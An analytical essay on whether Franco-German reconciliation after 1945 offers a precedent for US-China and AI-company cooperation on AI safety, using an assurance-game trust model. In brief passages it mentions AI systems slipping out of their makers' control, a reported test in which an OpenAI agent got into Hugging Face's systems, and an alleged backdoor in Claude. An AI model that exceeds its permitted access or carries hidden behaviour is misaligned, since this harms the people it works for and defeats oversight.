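# Franco-German Reconciliation after 1945 as a Precedent for Trust-Building on AI Safety

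## France, Germany and the AI rivals: what is being compared

Franco-German reconciliation is the process by which France and Germany, which fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, came to expect peaceful dealings with each other and built institutions together. It began a few years after the Second World War, while foreign troops still occupied Germany. People in other regions have often looked to it for lessons. In *The Limits and Opportunities of Reconciliation with West Germany*, the political scientist Lily Gardner Feldman writes that the war anniversaries of 2015 revived the question of whether Japan and East Asia could learn from it. She also warns that much of this thinking rests on an idealised picture of a process that was "long, messy and non-linear".

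AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether from accident, misuse or systems that act against their makers' wishes. Rivals could help each other by sharing warnings about dangerous incidents, comparing methods for testing new models, or jointly holding back from a step that each thinks too risky but fears the other will take. All of this makes the side that goes first vulnerable. France accepted a similar vulnerability when it let German industry, and later a German army, recover inside shared institutions.

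Nobody appears to have published this comparison at length. Writers on AI who want a precedent usually take one from the Cold War, either arms control or the contacts between American and Soviet scientists. When Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a line for AI incidents, some people likened it to the Cold War's "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). One point in favour of the Cold War analogy is that it concerns two armed rivals with no stronger power above them. But arms control left the two sides as enemies, while France and Germany stopped being a danger to each other. Decades of scholarship cover how they did so, but applying that history to AI is inference throughout, without similar scholarship to support it.

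### From occupation to the Treaty of Aachen

Germany defeated France in 1940 and occupied it for four years. After the German surrender in May 1945, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and France each governed a zone of Germany, which had no government of its own. French officials wanted to punish Germany, and France used its position to try to keep Germany weak. It wanted to separate the Rhineland from the rest of Germany and to place the mines and steelworks of the Ruhr under international control. It also wanted to tie the Saar, a small coal region on its border, to the French economy.

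France got only part of this. Britain and the United States wanted western Germany to recover, especially as relations with the Soviet Union broke down, and in 1949 the three western zones became the Federal Republic, or West Germany. In Gardner Feldman's account, France changed its policy once it saw that it could not stop the British and American plans and that working with Moscow was not producing results. She also credits leaders with vision, but the change came after a harsher policy had failed.

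On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany put their coal and steel under one authority. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, accepted, and the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) began work in 1952 with six member countries. France also proposed a common European army in 1950, but the French National Assembly blocked the plan in 1954. The Paris Agreements of that year provided another way to settle West Germany's sovereignty and allowed it to join NATO, the American-led military alliance. A 1956 treaty returned the Saar to Germany.

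Private contacts ran alongside the diplomacy, and some came before it. Gardner Feldman's *The principle and practice of ‘reconciliation’ in German foreign policy* (1999) gives religious leaders a primary role in thawing relations. French Protestants, for example, had a theological institute in Montpellier for German prisoners of war. Journalists, intellectuals and politicians in France formed a committee for exchanges with what they called the new Germany.

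Adenauer and the French president, Charles de Gaulle, signed the Élysée Treaty on 22 January 1963. It set a schedule of government meetings and led to a joint youth office. Gardner Feldman finds that apart from the meetings the treaty looked largely moribund until 1988, though popular accounts often end with the signing. The governments then created joint bodies for defence, finance, culture and the environment, and began to exchange civil servants, who worked in the other country's administration as though they were its nationals. French fear of German power also persisted. It showed in the policies of de Gaulle and François Mitterrand, and affected French reactions to German unification in 1989 and 1990.

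On 22 January 2019, the anniversary of the Élysée Treaty, President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel signed the Treaty of Aachen. It added a promise of mutual aid, including military force, if either country suffers an armed attack on its territory.

The pace of reconciliation matters for any comparison with AI. Schuman made his proposal five years after the German surrender, and another thirty-eight years passed before the two states had a working set of joint bodies. AI developers, by contrast, release stronger models every few months.

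### The relationship in 2026

France and Germany are close allies in 2026, and they are quarrelling over weapons. In June Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz gave up on the fighter jet at the centre of the Future Combat Air System, a €100 billion project that Macron and Merkel had launched in 2017. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) describes months of deadlock over control and specifications between France's Dassault Aviation and Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain. The two countries also wanted different aircraft. Merz said Germany did not need a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and he questioned whether it needed a new manned fighter at all. A German official quoted in Space War's *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan* (2026) blamed the companies, which "will not be able to come together". Work continues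 on the network that would link aircraft and drones.

This failure has some bearing on AI companies. Two friendly governments with every kind of official contact spent nine years on the project and could not get two firms to share control of one design. They might have pushed the firms harder if they had agreed on what the aircraft was for, but their trust in each other did not settle who would control a valuable technology.

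The fighter is one of several disputes. *Franco-German defense cooperation under strain as Macron, Merz meet* (Loeve and Rinke, 2026) lists delays to a joint battle tank, setbacks to a European drone, and growing competition in space, where Germany is pursuing its own military satellites alongside the European Union's planned constellation. A disagreement about how far Europe should depend on American weapons underlies these disputes. Euronews' *France, Germany struggle to get their act together on European defence* (2026) reported in September that deep strategic divisions were preventing an effective European approach.

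Yet that July Merz took a step that earlier German leaders had refused, announcing that German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise before the end of the year. Macron had proposed in March that European allies take part in such exercises and temporarily host French nuclear forces. France and Germany created a joint panel to take the idea forward, as Höller reported that month in *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans* (2026). Merz said that joining the exercise complemented NATO's arrangements, under which American nuclear bombs remain in Germany, according to the South China Morning Post's *France and Germany reach nuclear deal as Europe builds up defences* (2026). France keeps the decision to use its own weapons. When Merz made the announcement, the two full cabinets were meeting near Cologne, in the castle where de Gaulle and Adenauer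 had agreed on the idea of a friendship treaty in 1962.

The quarrels are about cost, control and suppliers. Neither government fears an attack by the other, and France is inviting German troops into exercises for the most sensitive part of its armed forces. Domestic politics is the larger uncertainty. Gulf Times' *Germany, France close ranks on defence after jet project collapse* (2026) notes that the far-right leader Marine Le Pen is a frontrunner for the French presidency in 2027 and that the far-right Alternative for Germany leads the German polls. Merz has said he would "extend a hand" to whoever wins in France. Joint institutions built up over sixty years may soon have to work under leaders who have little liking for them.

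### Gardner Feldman's four factors

To explain why reconciliation takes hold, Gardner Feldman uses four factors: history, institutions, leadership and international context.

She uses "history" to mean a continuing confrontation with the past. The side that did the harm has to acknowledge it, often at the prompting of the side that suffered. The injured side has to respond in some way, but it doesn't have to forgive. She thinks that demanding forgiveness could paralyse the process at the outset. The two sides can keep different accounts of the past as long as each account is heard.

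Institutions are the standing bodies between governments and the organised networks between societies. They give former enemies a place to confront each other as equals, and regular contact helps them find joint interests. Leadership matters because public support is never unanimous. Churches and citizens may push politicians to start, but in her view it is mostly political leaders who must set the public tone and handle the crises that follow. The international context covers the wider balance of power, which may encourage or deter reconciliation, and multilateral organisations, whose members have to deal with one another.

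In her account, reconciliation limits and softens disagreement but does not end it. By that standard, the dispute over the fighter jet is not a sign that reconciliation has failed.

The scheme works better as a checklist than as an explanation. Gardner Feldman drew it from patterns in German foreign policy and then applied it to Germany's relationships with France, Israel, Poland and the Czech Republic, so those cases cannot serve as an independent test. Germany was also the country that had done the harm in all four. Gardner Feldman says that the mix of factors varies from case to case but does not weigh them against one another, so the scheme cannot show whether France and Germany would have reconciled with one factor missing. This is a problem for the AI comparison because history, in her sense, is missing from both of the relationships in question.

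### Washington and Beijing, and the frontier developers

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI while racing each other to build it. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that they held a dialogue on it in September 2026 even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz points out that nobody has made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. According to China's summary, described by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi said the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse of AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*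 (2026) reported no major breakthrough at the summit, but did report plans for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but that his audience should have no illusions about their differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That article says the two sides have already agreed on the incident channel, while 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, describes it as something Washington hopes to build. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen that month, for the third time in the year. *Summarizing Shenzhen* (NCUSCR, 2026), a discussion of the summit by the National Committee on US-China Relations,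 includes AI safety among its subjects.

The other relationship is among frontier developers, the several companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba some way behind. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models. A developer that spends three extra months on safety tests bears the expense alone and may lose customers to a competitor in the meantime. Unlike states, companies have no armies or territory, their staff move from one to another, and competition law limits what they may agree among themselves. The American companies also answer to a single government, which could in principle enforce an agreement between them, whereas no authority can enforce one between Washington and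 Beijing.

Neither relationship looks much like that of France and Germany in 1945. The United States and China last fought each other in Korea, between 1950 and 1953, so they have less hatred to overcome. But neither they nor the AI companies share a memory of catastrophe like the one that gave French and German leaders a reason to take risks that voters might otherwise have punished.

None of the AI rivals has been defeated, as Germany was in 1945. The victors could impose limits on Germany before it had a government to object, and France could start from those limits when it decided how much to concede. Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate every limit, and either can withdraw. The companies are somewhat closer to Germany's position, since a government can regulate them without their consent.

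The third difference is that the AI rivals are in a race. France and West Germany competed for coal and export markets, but West Germany had no army until 1955, and neither country thought that being a year ahead in some technology might decide its future. Many people in AI do think a lead like that might be decisive. Berkowitz notes that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters.

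### When cooperation is worth the risk

A simple model helps to say what would have to change. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), studies trust with the assurance game, in which two sides each choose whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. Each side faces four possible results:

- R, if both cooperate
- T, if it exploits the other's cooperation
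- P, if neither cooperates
- S, if the other exploits it

A trustworthy side likes R best, then T, then P, then S, while an untrustworthy side prefers T to R and will cheat if it can. Trust is one side's estimate, p, of the chance that the other is trustworthy.

Suppose that trustworthy rivals cooperate and untrustworthy ones do not. A side that cooperates gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p. A side that holds back gets T with probability p and P with probability 1 − p. Cooperating is at least as good when

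pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P

and a little algebra turns this into

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The term P − S is what a side loses by cooperating with a cheat, and R − T is what it gains by cooperating with an honest partner. Take R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. The possible loss is 2 and the possible gain is 1, so a side should cooperate only if it is at least two-thirds sure of the other. Moving any one payoff by a single point in the right direction brings the threshold down to a half:

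| What changes | R | T | P | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Being exploited hurts less | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Exploiting the other pays less | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Failing to cooperate is worse for both | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Cooperating together pays more | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these payoffs for France in 1950, let alone for an AI company. The formula is useful because it separates mechanisms that people tend to lump together as "building trust". A guarantor, meaning a stronger third party that protects each side if the other breaks its word, raises S. Limits on what a rival could do with its strength lower T. A common danger lowers P. Costly signals, meaning steps that a side planning to cheat would be unwilling to take, raise p without changing the threshold. The later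 sections examine which term each Franco-German mechanism changed, and whether anything in AI could change the same one.

Under the formula, trust-building can't help if a side values winning above safe progress together, because its T is then higher than its R and no value of p makes cooperation worthwhile for it. Taken literally, Trump's remark about beating China would put the United States in that position. But each act has its own payoffs. Warning a rival about an accident gives up little advantage in the race, so R can exceed T for that act even for governments that would never agree to slow down. This may be why an incident channel came early.

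This simple version leaves out much of what made Franco-German reconciliation difficult. It has one round, while real rivals meet again and can punish cheating later. It treats each side as a single actor with fixed preferences, but elections change governments. It assumes that a trustworthy rival will cooperate, though a rival with good intentions may hold back because it doubts yours. It also holds power constant, which leaves out the commitment problem, where a side struggles to promise restraint because it will later be strong enough to break the promise. In 1950, France worried at least as much about a stronger Germany in the future as about Germany as it was then.

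AI adds two difficulties. If five companies make a bargain that a single cheat can ruin, each must trust four others at once. If their intentions are independent, a company that needs to be two-thirds sure that all the others will keep the bargain must be about 90% sure of each one. The model also assumes that a side that means to keep its promise can do so, but a developer may sincerely promise that its systems will not do something dangerous and be wrong about them.

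## American protection and the shared Soviet threat

France took a risk with West Germany in 1950. West Germany had more people and a stronger steel industry, and the German army had defeated France in six weeks in 1940. Shared institutions would help Germany recover, and nobody could promise that a recovered Germany would stay friendly. But the United States had committed to defending France against the Soviet Union, and it kept the soldiers for that defence in Germany, where they could also watch the Germans.

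### How the United States became the guarantor

In June 1947 the American secretary of state, George Marshall, offered aid for European recovery if the Europeans would draw up a programme together. Sixteen countries did so, and in 1948 they set up a permanent organisation to coordinate their plans and help divide the aid, which came to about $13 billion over four years. *European integration and the Cold War* says the plan's creators wanted it to encourage European unity as well as strengthen the West in the Cold War. The plan covered western Germany from the start, so French officials had to plan their country's recovery alongside Germany's, but they had American dollars to help pay for it.

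A military promise followed on 4 April 1949, when the United States, Canada and ten European countries, including France, signed the North Atlantic Treaty. Each agreed to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, while keeping the right to decide what help to send. Four days later, Secretary of State Dean Acheson sent President Truman the agreements on Germany that the Americans, British and French had just signed (*Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Truman*, 1949). They set out which powers the occupiers would keep once West Germany had its own government. France thus agreed to the terms for a new German state in the same week that it received the treaty's guarantee.

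American troops in Germany made the promise easier to believe. They had entered the country as conquerors but stayed to defend it, and after war broke out in Korea, Washington sent four more divisions to Europe. *France and the German Question, 1945–1955* (Creswell and Trachtenberg, 2003) argues that this arrangement suited France well. As long as Soviet forces remained in eastern Germany, American forces would remain in the west, where they protected France from both of its possible enemies, the Soviet Union and Germany. A West Germany that relied on the Western powers for its defence could hardly turn against them.

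Washington also urged Paris to take the initiative. In October 1949 Acheson told American diplomats that only France could lead in bringing West Germany into western Europe. In *Telegram from Dean Acheson to the US Embassy in Paris* (1949), he offered support and "every safeguard we can reasonably be asked to provide". He also wrote that further aid did not depend on a French initiative and that the United States should not put pressure on France. Eleven days later he wrote to Schuman himself, and in a covering note, *Letter from Dean Acheson to Robert Schuman (Washington, 30 October 1949)*, he admitted to a "fateful sense that time was running out".

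The main letter, *Letter from Dean Acheson to Robert Schuman (30 October 1949)*, sets out the logic of a guarantee. Acheson proposed giving the Germans an "advance" of goodwill that they had not yet fully earned. He thought this wise because allied controls on German arms and industry, and the powers that the occupiers had kept, were already in place as safeguards. France could trust Germany before Germany had proved trustworthy, because a mistake would not be ruinous.

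Schuman made his proposal six months later. Acheson had been in Paris the day before the announcement but later told the British and French that he had played no part in it. American diplomats then worked to get the treaty finished and ratified, and the U.S. State Department's *Efforts by the United States to assure the completion and ratification* collects their correspondence.

American aims sometimes hindered reconciliation. In September 1950 the Americans demanded a public decision to rearm West Germany. Schuman accepted the principle but wanted to keep any agreement secret until French opinion was ready. Jean Monnet, who had devised the coal and steel plan, feared that the Germans would bargain harder once the West needed their soldiers. In 1954, as the project for a European army collapsed, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told his advisers that the United States might have to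 "disengage" from Europe. He also warned the French ambassador that the assurances Washington had attached to the European army would not carry over to a substitute. The French and British pushed ahead with one anyway, and Creswell and Trachtenberg find that the French were happier with it than Dulles was.

### What a guarantee does to the threshold

In the trust model, a guarantor raises S, the result of being exploited. Suppose that it steps in with probability q and, when it does, restores the exploited side to P, the result of not cooperating at all. The possible loss then shrinks from P − S to (1 − q)(P − S), and cooperation is worthwhile when

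p ≥ (1 − q)(P − S) / ((R − T) + (1 − q)(P − S)).

With the same starting payoffs as before (4, 3, 2 and 0), the threshold without a guarantor is two-thirds. It falls to a half if the guarantor is 50% likely to act, and to one-sixth if the guarantor is 90% likely to act. In the last case, France could have cooperated with Germany even if it thought Germany was probably untrustworthy.

This makes French cooperation under American protection in the early 1950s poor evidence of French trust in the Germans, because a well-protected government needs very little trust to cooperate. If Dulles had followed through on his talk of disengaging and cut q to zero, the old threshold would have returned, and France would have needed good reasons of its own to trust German intentions. A guarantee doesn't supply such reasons, but it gives two sides time to collect them.

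The guarantee also lowered West Germany's T, its payoff from cheating. Adenauer's government had little to gain by cheating France while it relied on France's ally, the United States, for its defence.

### What drove France and Germany together

American protection helps explain how France could risk cooperating with Germany. Scholars disagree about why France wanted to cooperate and why it chose common institutions over an ordinary alliance.

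In *Europe's Troubles* (2011), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that western European countries built a common economy, and kept it going through the Cold War, because none of them could match the Soviet Union alone. In his book *Europe United* (2010), he argues that France and West Germany were also balancing against each other. His case rests heavily on motive and timing. The Soviet advantage was enormous, European governments knew it, and they began to give up national control over parts of their economies when the Cold War was at its height.

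Britain is a problem for this argument because it also feared the Soviet Union but stayed out. Rosato replies that the English Channel made Britain feel safer. Moravcsik (2013), in *Did Power Politics Cause European Integration?*, objects that Rosato's chapters on Britain offer no direct evidence connecting that sense of safety to any decision on coal and steel or the European army. The failure of the European army is a second problem, because a joint army would have done far more against the Soviets than a coal market. Rosato suggests that governments could create an army quickly in a crisis, but not a common economy. Moravcsik finds no sign in the book that any leader at the time reasoned this way.

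Other critics, including Ulrich Krotz and Richard Maher, replied to Rosato in the journal *International Security* in 2012. They pointed out that the countries of North America never pooled their economies to counterbalance the United States, and that western Europe left foreign policy and defence almost entirely to national governments and NATO. Krotz and Maher also asked how coal, market rules and farm subsidies were supposed to match Soviet power. They think the main aim of European integration was to end the rivalry between France and Germany.

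Moravcsik argues that economic interest mattered most and geopolitics second. *The Choice for Europe* (1998) tests both explanations on fifteen cases, each covering one government's part in a major negotiation. Geopolitics and related ideas had an important effect in seven cases and fundamentally changed the outcome in three. The cases start with the talks that opened at Messina in 1955, so they cannot settle why France acted in 1950.

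The historian Alan Milward, writing about the earlier years, argued in *The Reconstruction of Europe* (1984) that France needed German coal and coke for its plan to modernise its industry, and that common rules were a way to secure them. He thought governments integrated to strengthen the nation-state rather than move beyond it. *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan* (1950), sent three days after Schuman's announcement, partly supports him. The problems Acheson listed included the inability of French steel to compete with German steel, but also American insistence on integrating Germany and American doubts about whether France could lead. Milward later combined the two kinds of motive under the name "national strategy", as Moravcsik notes.

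Craig Parsons, another political scientist, gives more weight to ideas. In *A Certain Idea of Europe* (2003), he shows that French politicians from the same party, with similar voters and facing the same Germany, disagreed about what kind of Europe to build. If their positions had depended on interests, their disagreements should have followed differences in interest. Parsons concludes that supranational institutions came about because leaders who believed in them, such as Schuman, held office at the right moments. Economic interests then made the institutions hard to abandon. His argument explains the form that cooperation took better than it explains why so many French politicians wanted some settlement with Germany.

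Creswell and Trachtenberg argue that France's leading ministers had never believed in the harsh policy toward Germany as firmly as they claimed, whereas in Gardner Feldman's account France gave it up once its leaders saw that the policy was failing. Ministers could not openly join an American plan for German recovery, because the Communists sat in the French government until 1947 and the public was hostile to Germany, but in private they were more flexible. Georges Bidault, the foreign minister, was already calling the German danger a "convenient myth" in September 1945, and in August 1946 he told the Americans that France's official policy on Germany had been a mistake. When Marshall complained in February 1948 that French fears of Germany were out of date, Schuman and Bidault agreed with him.

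Much of this evidence comes from conversations with American diplomats, and French ministers had good reason to tell the Americans what they wanted to hear. But internal French papers support the same conclusion. A foreign ministry official argued in 1947 that keeping Germany down would not stop it from flirting with the Russians. A ministry note of November 1950 recorded that Paris and Washington agreed in principle on German rearmament. Even Jules Moch, the minister most hostile to rearmament, told colleagues that the mistake would be to accept it before Western forces were ready. A later collection of archival research, *France and the German question, 1945–1990*, also finds French policy more constructive than earlier historians had thought.

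Every country in western Europe faced the Soviet threat, so the threat alone cannot explain why France and West Germany pooled their coal and steel while Britain did not. A book review from Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, calls it "clearly not enough" to account for a lasting rapprochement. The threat does explain much about the timing, because it kept American troops in Germany and gave French ministers a reason to want the Germans on their side before they had grounds to trust them. The economic and ideological accounts better explain what the governments then built.

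### What happened when the threat went away

The end of the Cold War was a natural test for these theories. Stephen Van Evera's *Primed for Peace* reported that some observers warned Europe might go back to its old wars once the superpowers left. Twenty years later, Rosato still expected western Europe's economic community to decline. He wrote that its members had no strong strategic reason to keep it now that the Soviet Union was gone, and that it had begun to weaken.

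France and Germany instead tied themselves more closely together. They gave up their currencies for the euro, and the European Union took in much of the former Soviet bloc. Krotz and Maher argue that German unification sped up the plans for a common currency, which is the opposite of what Rosato's theory implies. The dates leave some room for argument, because European leaders agreed on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the currency union, about two weeks before the Soviet Union formally dissolved in December 1991. But Soviet armies were already leaving central Europe, and few people in Paris or Bonn can have seen the euro as a defence against them.

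The relationship has lasted thirty-five years without the Soviet threat, so it did not need that threat to continue. Events after 1991 cannot show whether it could have begun without the threat, because by then the two countries had forty years of joint institutions and trade, and a generation of politicians who had never known the other side as an enemy.

American troops also stayed in Germany after 1991 and NATO survived, so Europe still had American protection once the Soviet threat was gone. An American withdrawal would be a fairer test of how much reconciliation depends on that protection, and European governments have begun to plan for something like it. German participation in a French nuclear exercise suggests that the two countries would respond by moving closer together, at least on nuclear defense, though the collapse of their joint fighter project suggests the opposite. Russia's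 war in Ukraine would make the effect of a withdrawal harder to isolate, because Europe again faces an outside threat.

### No guarantor for Washington and Beijing

The United States could protect France if Germany broke its promises, but no country is strong enough to protect the United States or China if the other breaks a promise about AI. The United Nations has no power to compel either of them. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that his government would reject any global mechanism to control the technology, Stan reported. Unlike the two countries, competing American companies are at least subject to one government.

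Each country does have nuclear weapons, which limit how badly the other could treat it and therefore how low S can be. But this limit is only as reliable as the belief that AI will not undermine those weapons, and people who expect a decisive lead in AI doubt that belief.

Without a guarantor, rivals can still cooperate in ways that would do them little harm if the other side exploited them. Several American experts in effect recommend this. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either making its safety measures depend on the other's. Their model is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each side had its own reasons for that policy and would have kept to it anyway.

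Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, sets limits on what such an exchange should include. The two sides could compare how they organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, but they should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or any specialist biological knowledge. Such limits keep S close to P. They also keep the talks away from whether either country would slow down, which is the question where a guarantor would matter most.

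### Can AI risk replace the Soviet Union?

In 2026 the United States and China named one common danger, the misuse of AI by non-state actors. After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two governments would work out a protocol to keep such actors from getting hold of powerful models. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), both sides could accept this account of a shared threat because it moved attention away from their military rivalry. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on malicious use, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. In July the chair's statement at China's main AI conference called for cooperation against misuse by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks. Xiao (2026) describes these documents in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety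 Despite Mutual Distrust* and considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising place to start.

They agree less on loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their makers' wishes and that people cannot stop. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. According to China's summary of the September meeting, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate on it. The White House had not published its own summary by the next morning. Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a hoax earlier that month, and a few hours before the meeting he posted that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice.

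Loss of control also differs from the Soviet threat because the rivals it is supposed to unite are partly creating the danger themselves. The Soviet army would have been there whatever France and West Germany did, and disunity between them could only help it. An AI system that escapes control would probably come from a leading developer's own programme. Most of those developers are American or Chinese, and racing makes such an accident more likely.

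In the trust model, a danger of one's own making is not simply a worse basis for cooperation than an outside enemy. In the table below, the danger lowers every result in which it is present by one point.

| Where a side thinks the danger comes from | R | T | P | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common danger | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| An outside enemy that gains if both fail to cooperate | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
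| Any programme that races, including its own | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Only the rival's programme | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 |

If a side believes that its own racing is dangerous, AI risk lowers the threshold as much as an outside enemy does. The side gains less from exploiting its rival, because whoever races ahead alone may be the one that has the accident. A side that meant to cheat might even change its mind, if the danger made winning the race less attractive than joint restraint. But if each side thinks that only the other's programme is dangerous, the threshold stays the same, because failing to cooperate and being exploited become worse by the same amount.

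Much therefore depends on whether leaders fear their own AI systems, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, ran its own tests for extreme risks, and that a co-founder of Anthropic found the results similar to his company's. In June Washington restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, which shows that it considered American AI dangerous, though mainly in foreign hands. Xiao describes a test in which an OpenAI agent reportedly got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident. More such accidents could persuade both governments that their own programmes are dangerous.

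Misuse by criminals and terrorists looks more like the Soviet threat, because the attackers belong to neither side. Singer argues that neither government can contain the worst cases alone, since a model built in either country can do harm anywhere. But the comparison is imperfect, because criminals get their tools from the rivals' own companies and the remedies burden the two sides unequally. Most Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download and alter them, which makes their safeguards hard to maintain. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. The two governments could also cooperate closely against criminals without slowing their AI race, much as rival countries' police forces share information on drug smuggling.

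A stronger objection is that each government regards the other as a bigger threat than any they share. Washington has accused Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers, and Bessent has floated sanctions against those companies. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and he called keeping that lead "of utmost importance". Some supporters of the talks also value them as a way to study an opponent. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that the dialogue would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

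French ministers could cooperate with Germany while still worrying about it because they feared the Soviet Union more. By February 1948, Bidault was telling the American ambassador that Russia was a menace and that Germany, for the moment, was not. No American or Chinese leader has yet treated AI as a greater threat than the other country.

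## Limiting German power before it returned

West Germany had no army when Schuman made his proposal in May 1950. The Allies had disbanded the old one, banned arms production and kept troops in the country. Division had also reduced Germany's population advantage over France. The German Reich had nearly 80 million people in 1939, while West Germany had about 50 million and France some 42 million. French politicians worried about the time when West Germany would be rich, sovereign and armed. Between 1950 and 1954 they looked for limits that would outlast the occupation.

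### The European army

The Korean War made the question of German rearmament urgent. The Americans asked for German soldiers in September 1950, and on 24 October the French prime minister, René Pleven, replied with a plan for a European army. West Germany would supply men but have no army, general staff or defence ministry of its own. Its soldiers would serve in small units mixed with those of other countries, under a European defence minister, so West Germany could not decide on its own when they would fight. The other members would put only part of their forces into the common army.

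On 27 May 1952 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty for a European Defence Community (EDC). By then the small mixed units had grown into something close to national divisions. An unpublished agreement fixed the size of each country's contribution. A footnote in the UK Foreign Office's *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955) gives West Germany's share as 12 divisions, about 1,350 aircraft and a light coastal navy.

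West Germany and the three smallest members ratified the European Defence Community (EDC) treaty, and Italy was ready to follow, but French governments put off the vote for two years. According to CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty*, from an online archive on European integration, Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France tried to make the treaty less supranational. When his partners refused, he declined to make it a matter of confidence in his government. On 30 August 1954 the National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to postpone the debate, which ended the treaty's chances without a vote on the treaty itself. *Final Vote*, a newspaper report from Paris that night, describes three days of argument followed by a ballot that took little more than half an hour.

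One of three reasons the historian Emmanuel Mourlon-Druol gives for the rejection is that the fear that had produced the plan had mostly faded by 1954. Stalin had died and the fighting in Korea had stopped. The plan had begun as a way to control German soldiers, but the treaty would also have put many French soldiers under shared command. The veteran politician Édouard Herriot told the deputies that it "would mean the end of France".

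### What West Germany accepted in Paris

The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, found a substitute in the Brussels Treaty of 1948, in which Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had promised to defend one another. Its preamble mentioned the possible "renewal by Germany of a policy of aggression". In Paris on 23 October 1954, the five admitted West Germany and Italy and replaced those words with a phrase about European integration. The enlarged group became Western European Union (WEU). Other agreements signed that day ended the occupation and invited West Germany into NATO. The WEU protocols took effect on 6 May 1955, once all seven members had ratified them and West Germany had joined NATO.

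| What West Germany accepted | What it took to relax the limit |
|---|---|
| At most 12 divisions and about 1,350 aircraft under NATO command | Agreement of all seven WEU members |
| No manufacture of long-range or guided missiles, strategic bombers, warships over 3,000 tons or submarines over 350 tons | A West German request, a recommendation from NATO's commander and a two-thirds vote in WEU |
| No manufacture of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory | No procedure for lifting it |

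France alone could veto a thirteenth German division, but it would have needed two other members to vote with it to block a German missile, because approval required a two-thirds majority, or five of the seven members.

The troop ceilings also applied to France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, so on paper West Germany was one of several countries under limits. But they covered only forces under NATO command on the European mainland, and France could keep other troops for its colonies. When a British member of parliament asked Eden what would stop West Germany from raising separate national forces, Eden replied that it would have none beyond internal defence and police units, whose size WEU would settle (Hansard, 1954). Britain also promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the mainland, so France would not be left alone with the new German army. Britain could withdraw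 them against the wishes of most WEU members only in an overseas emergency.

The ban on nuclear weapons was narrower than later summaries suggest. German History in Documents and Images' introduction to the *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954) says West Germany renounced their "development, production, and use". In the text itself, Chancellor Adenauer promises only that West Germany will not manufacture them "in its territory". The British politician Woodrow Wyatt noticed in 1954 that no article expressly limited German nuclear stocks. According to Hansard, Eden answered that the new arms-control agency's powers already covered possession. The gap mattered in 1957, when the French, West German and Italian defence ministers secretly agreed to work together on nuclear weapons. De Gaulle ended the project the following year.

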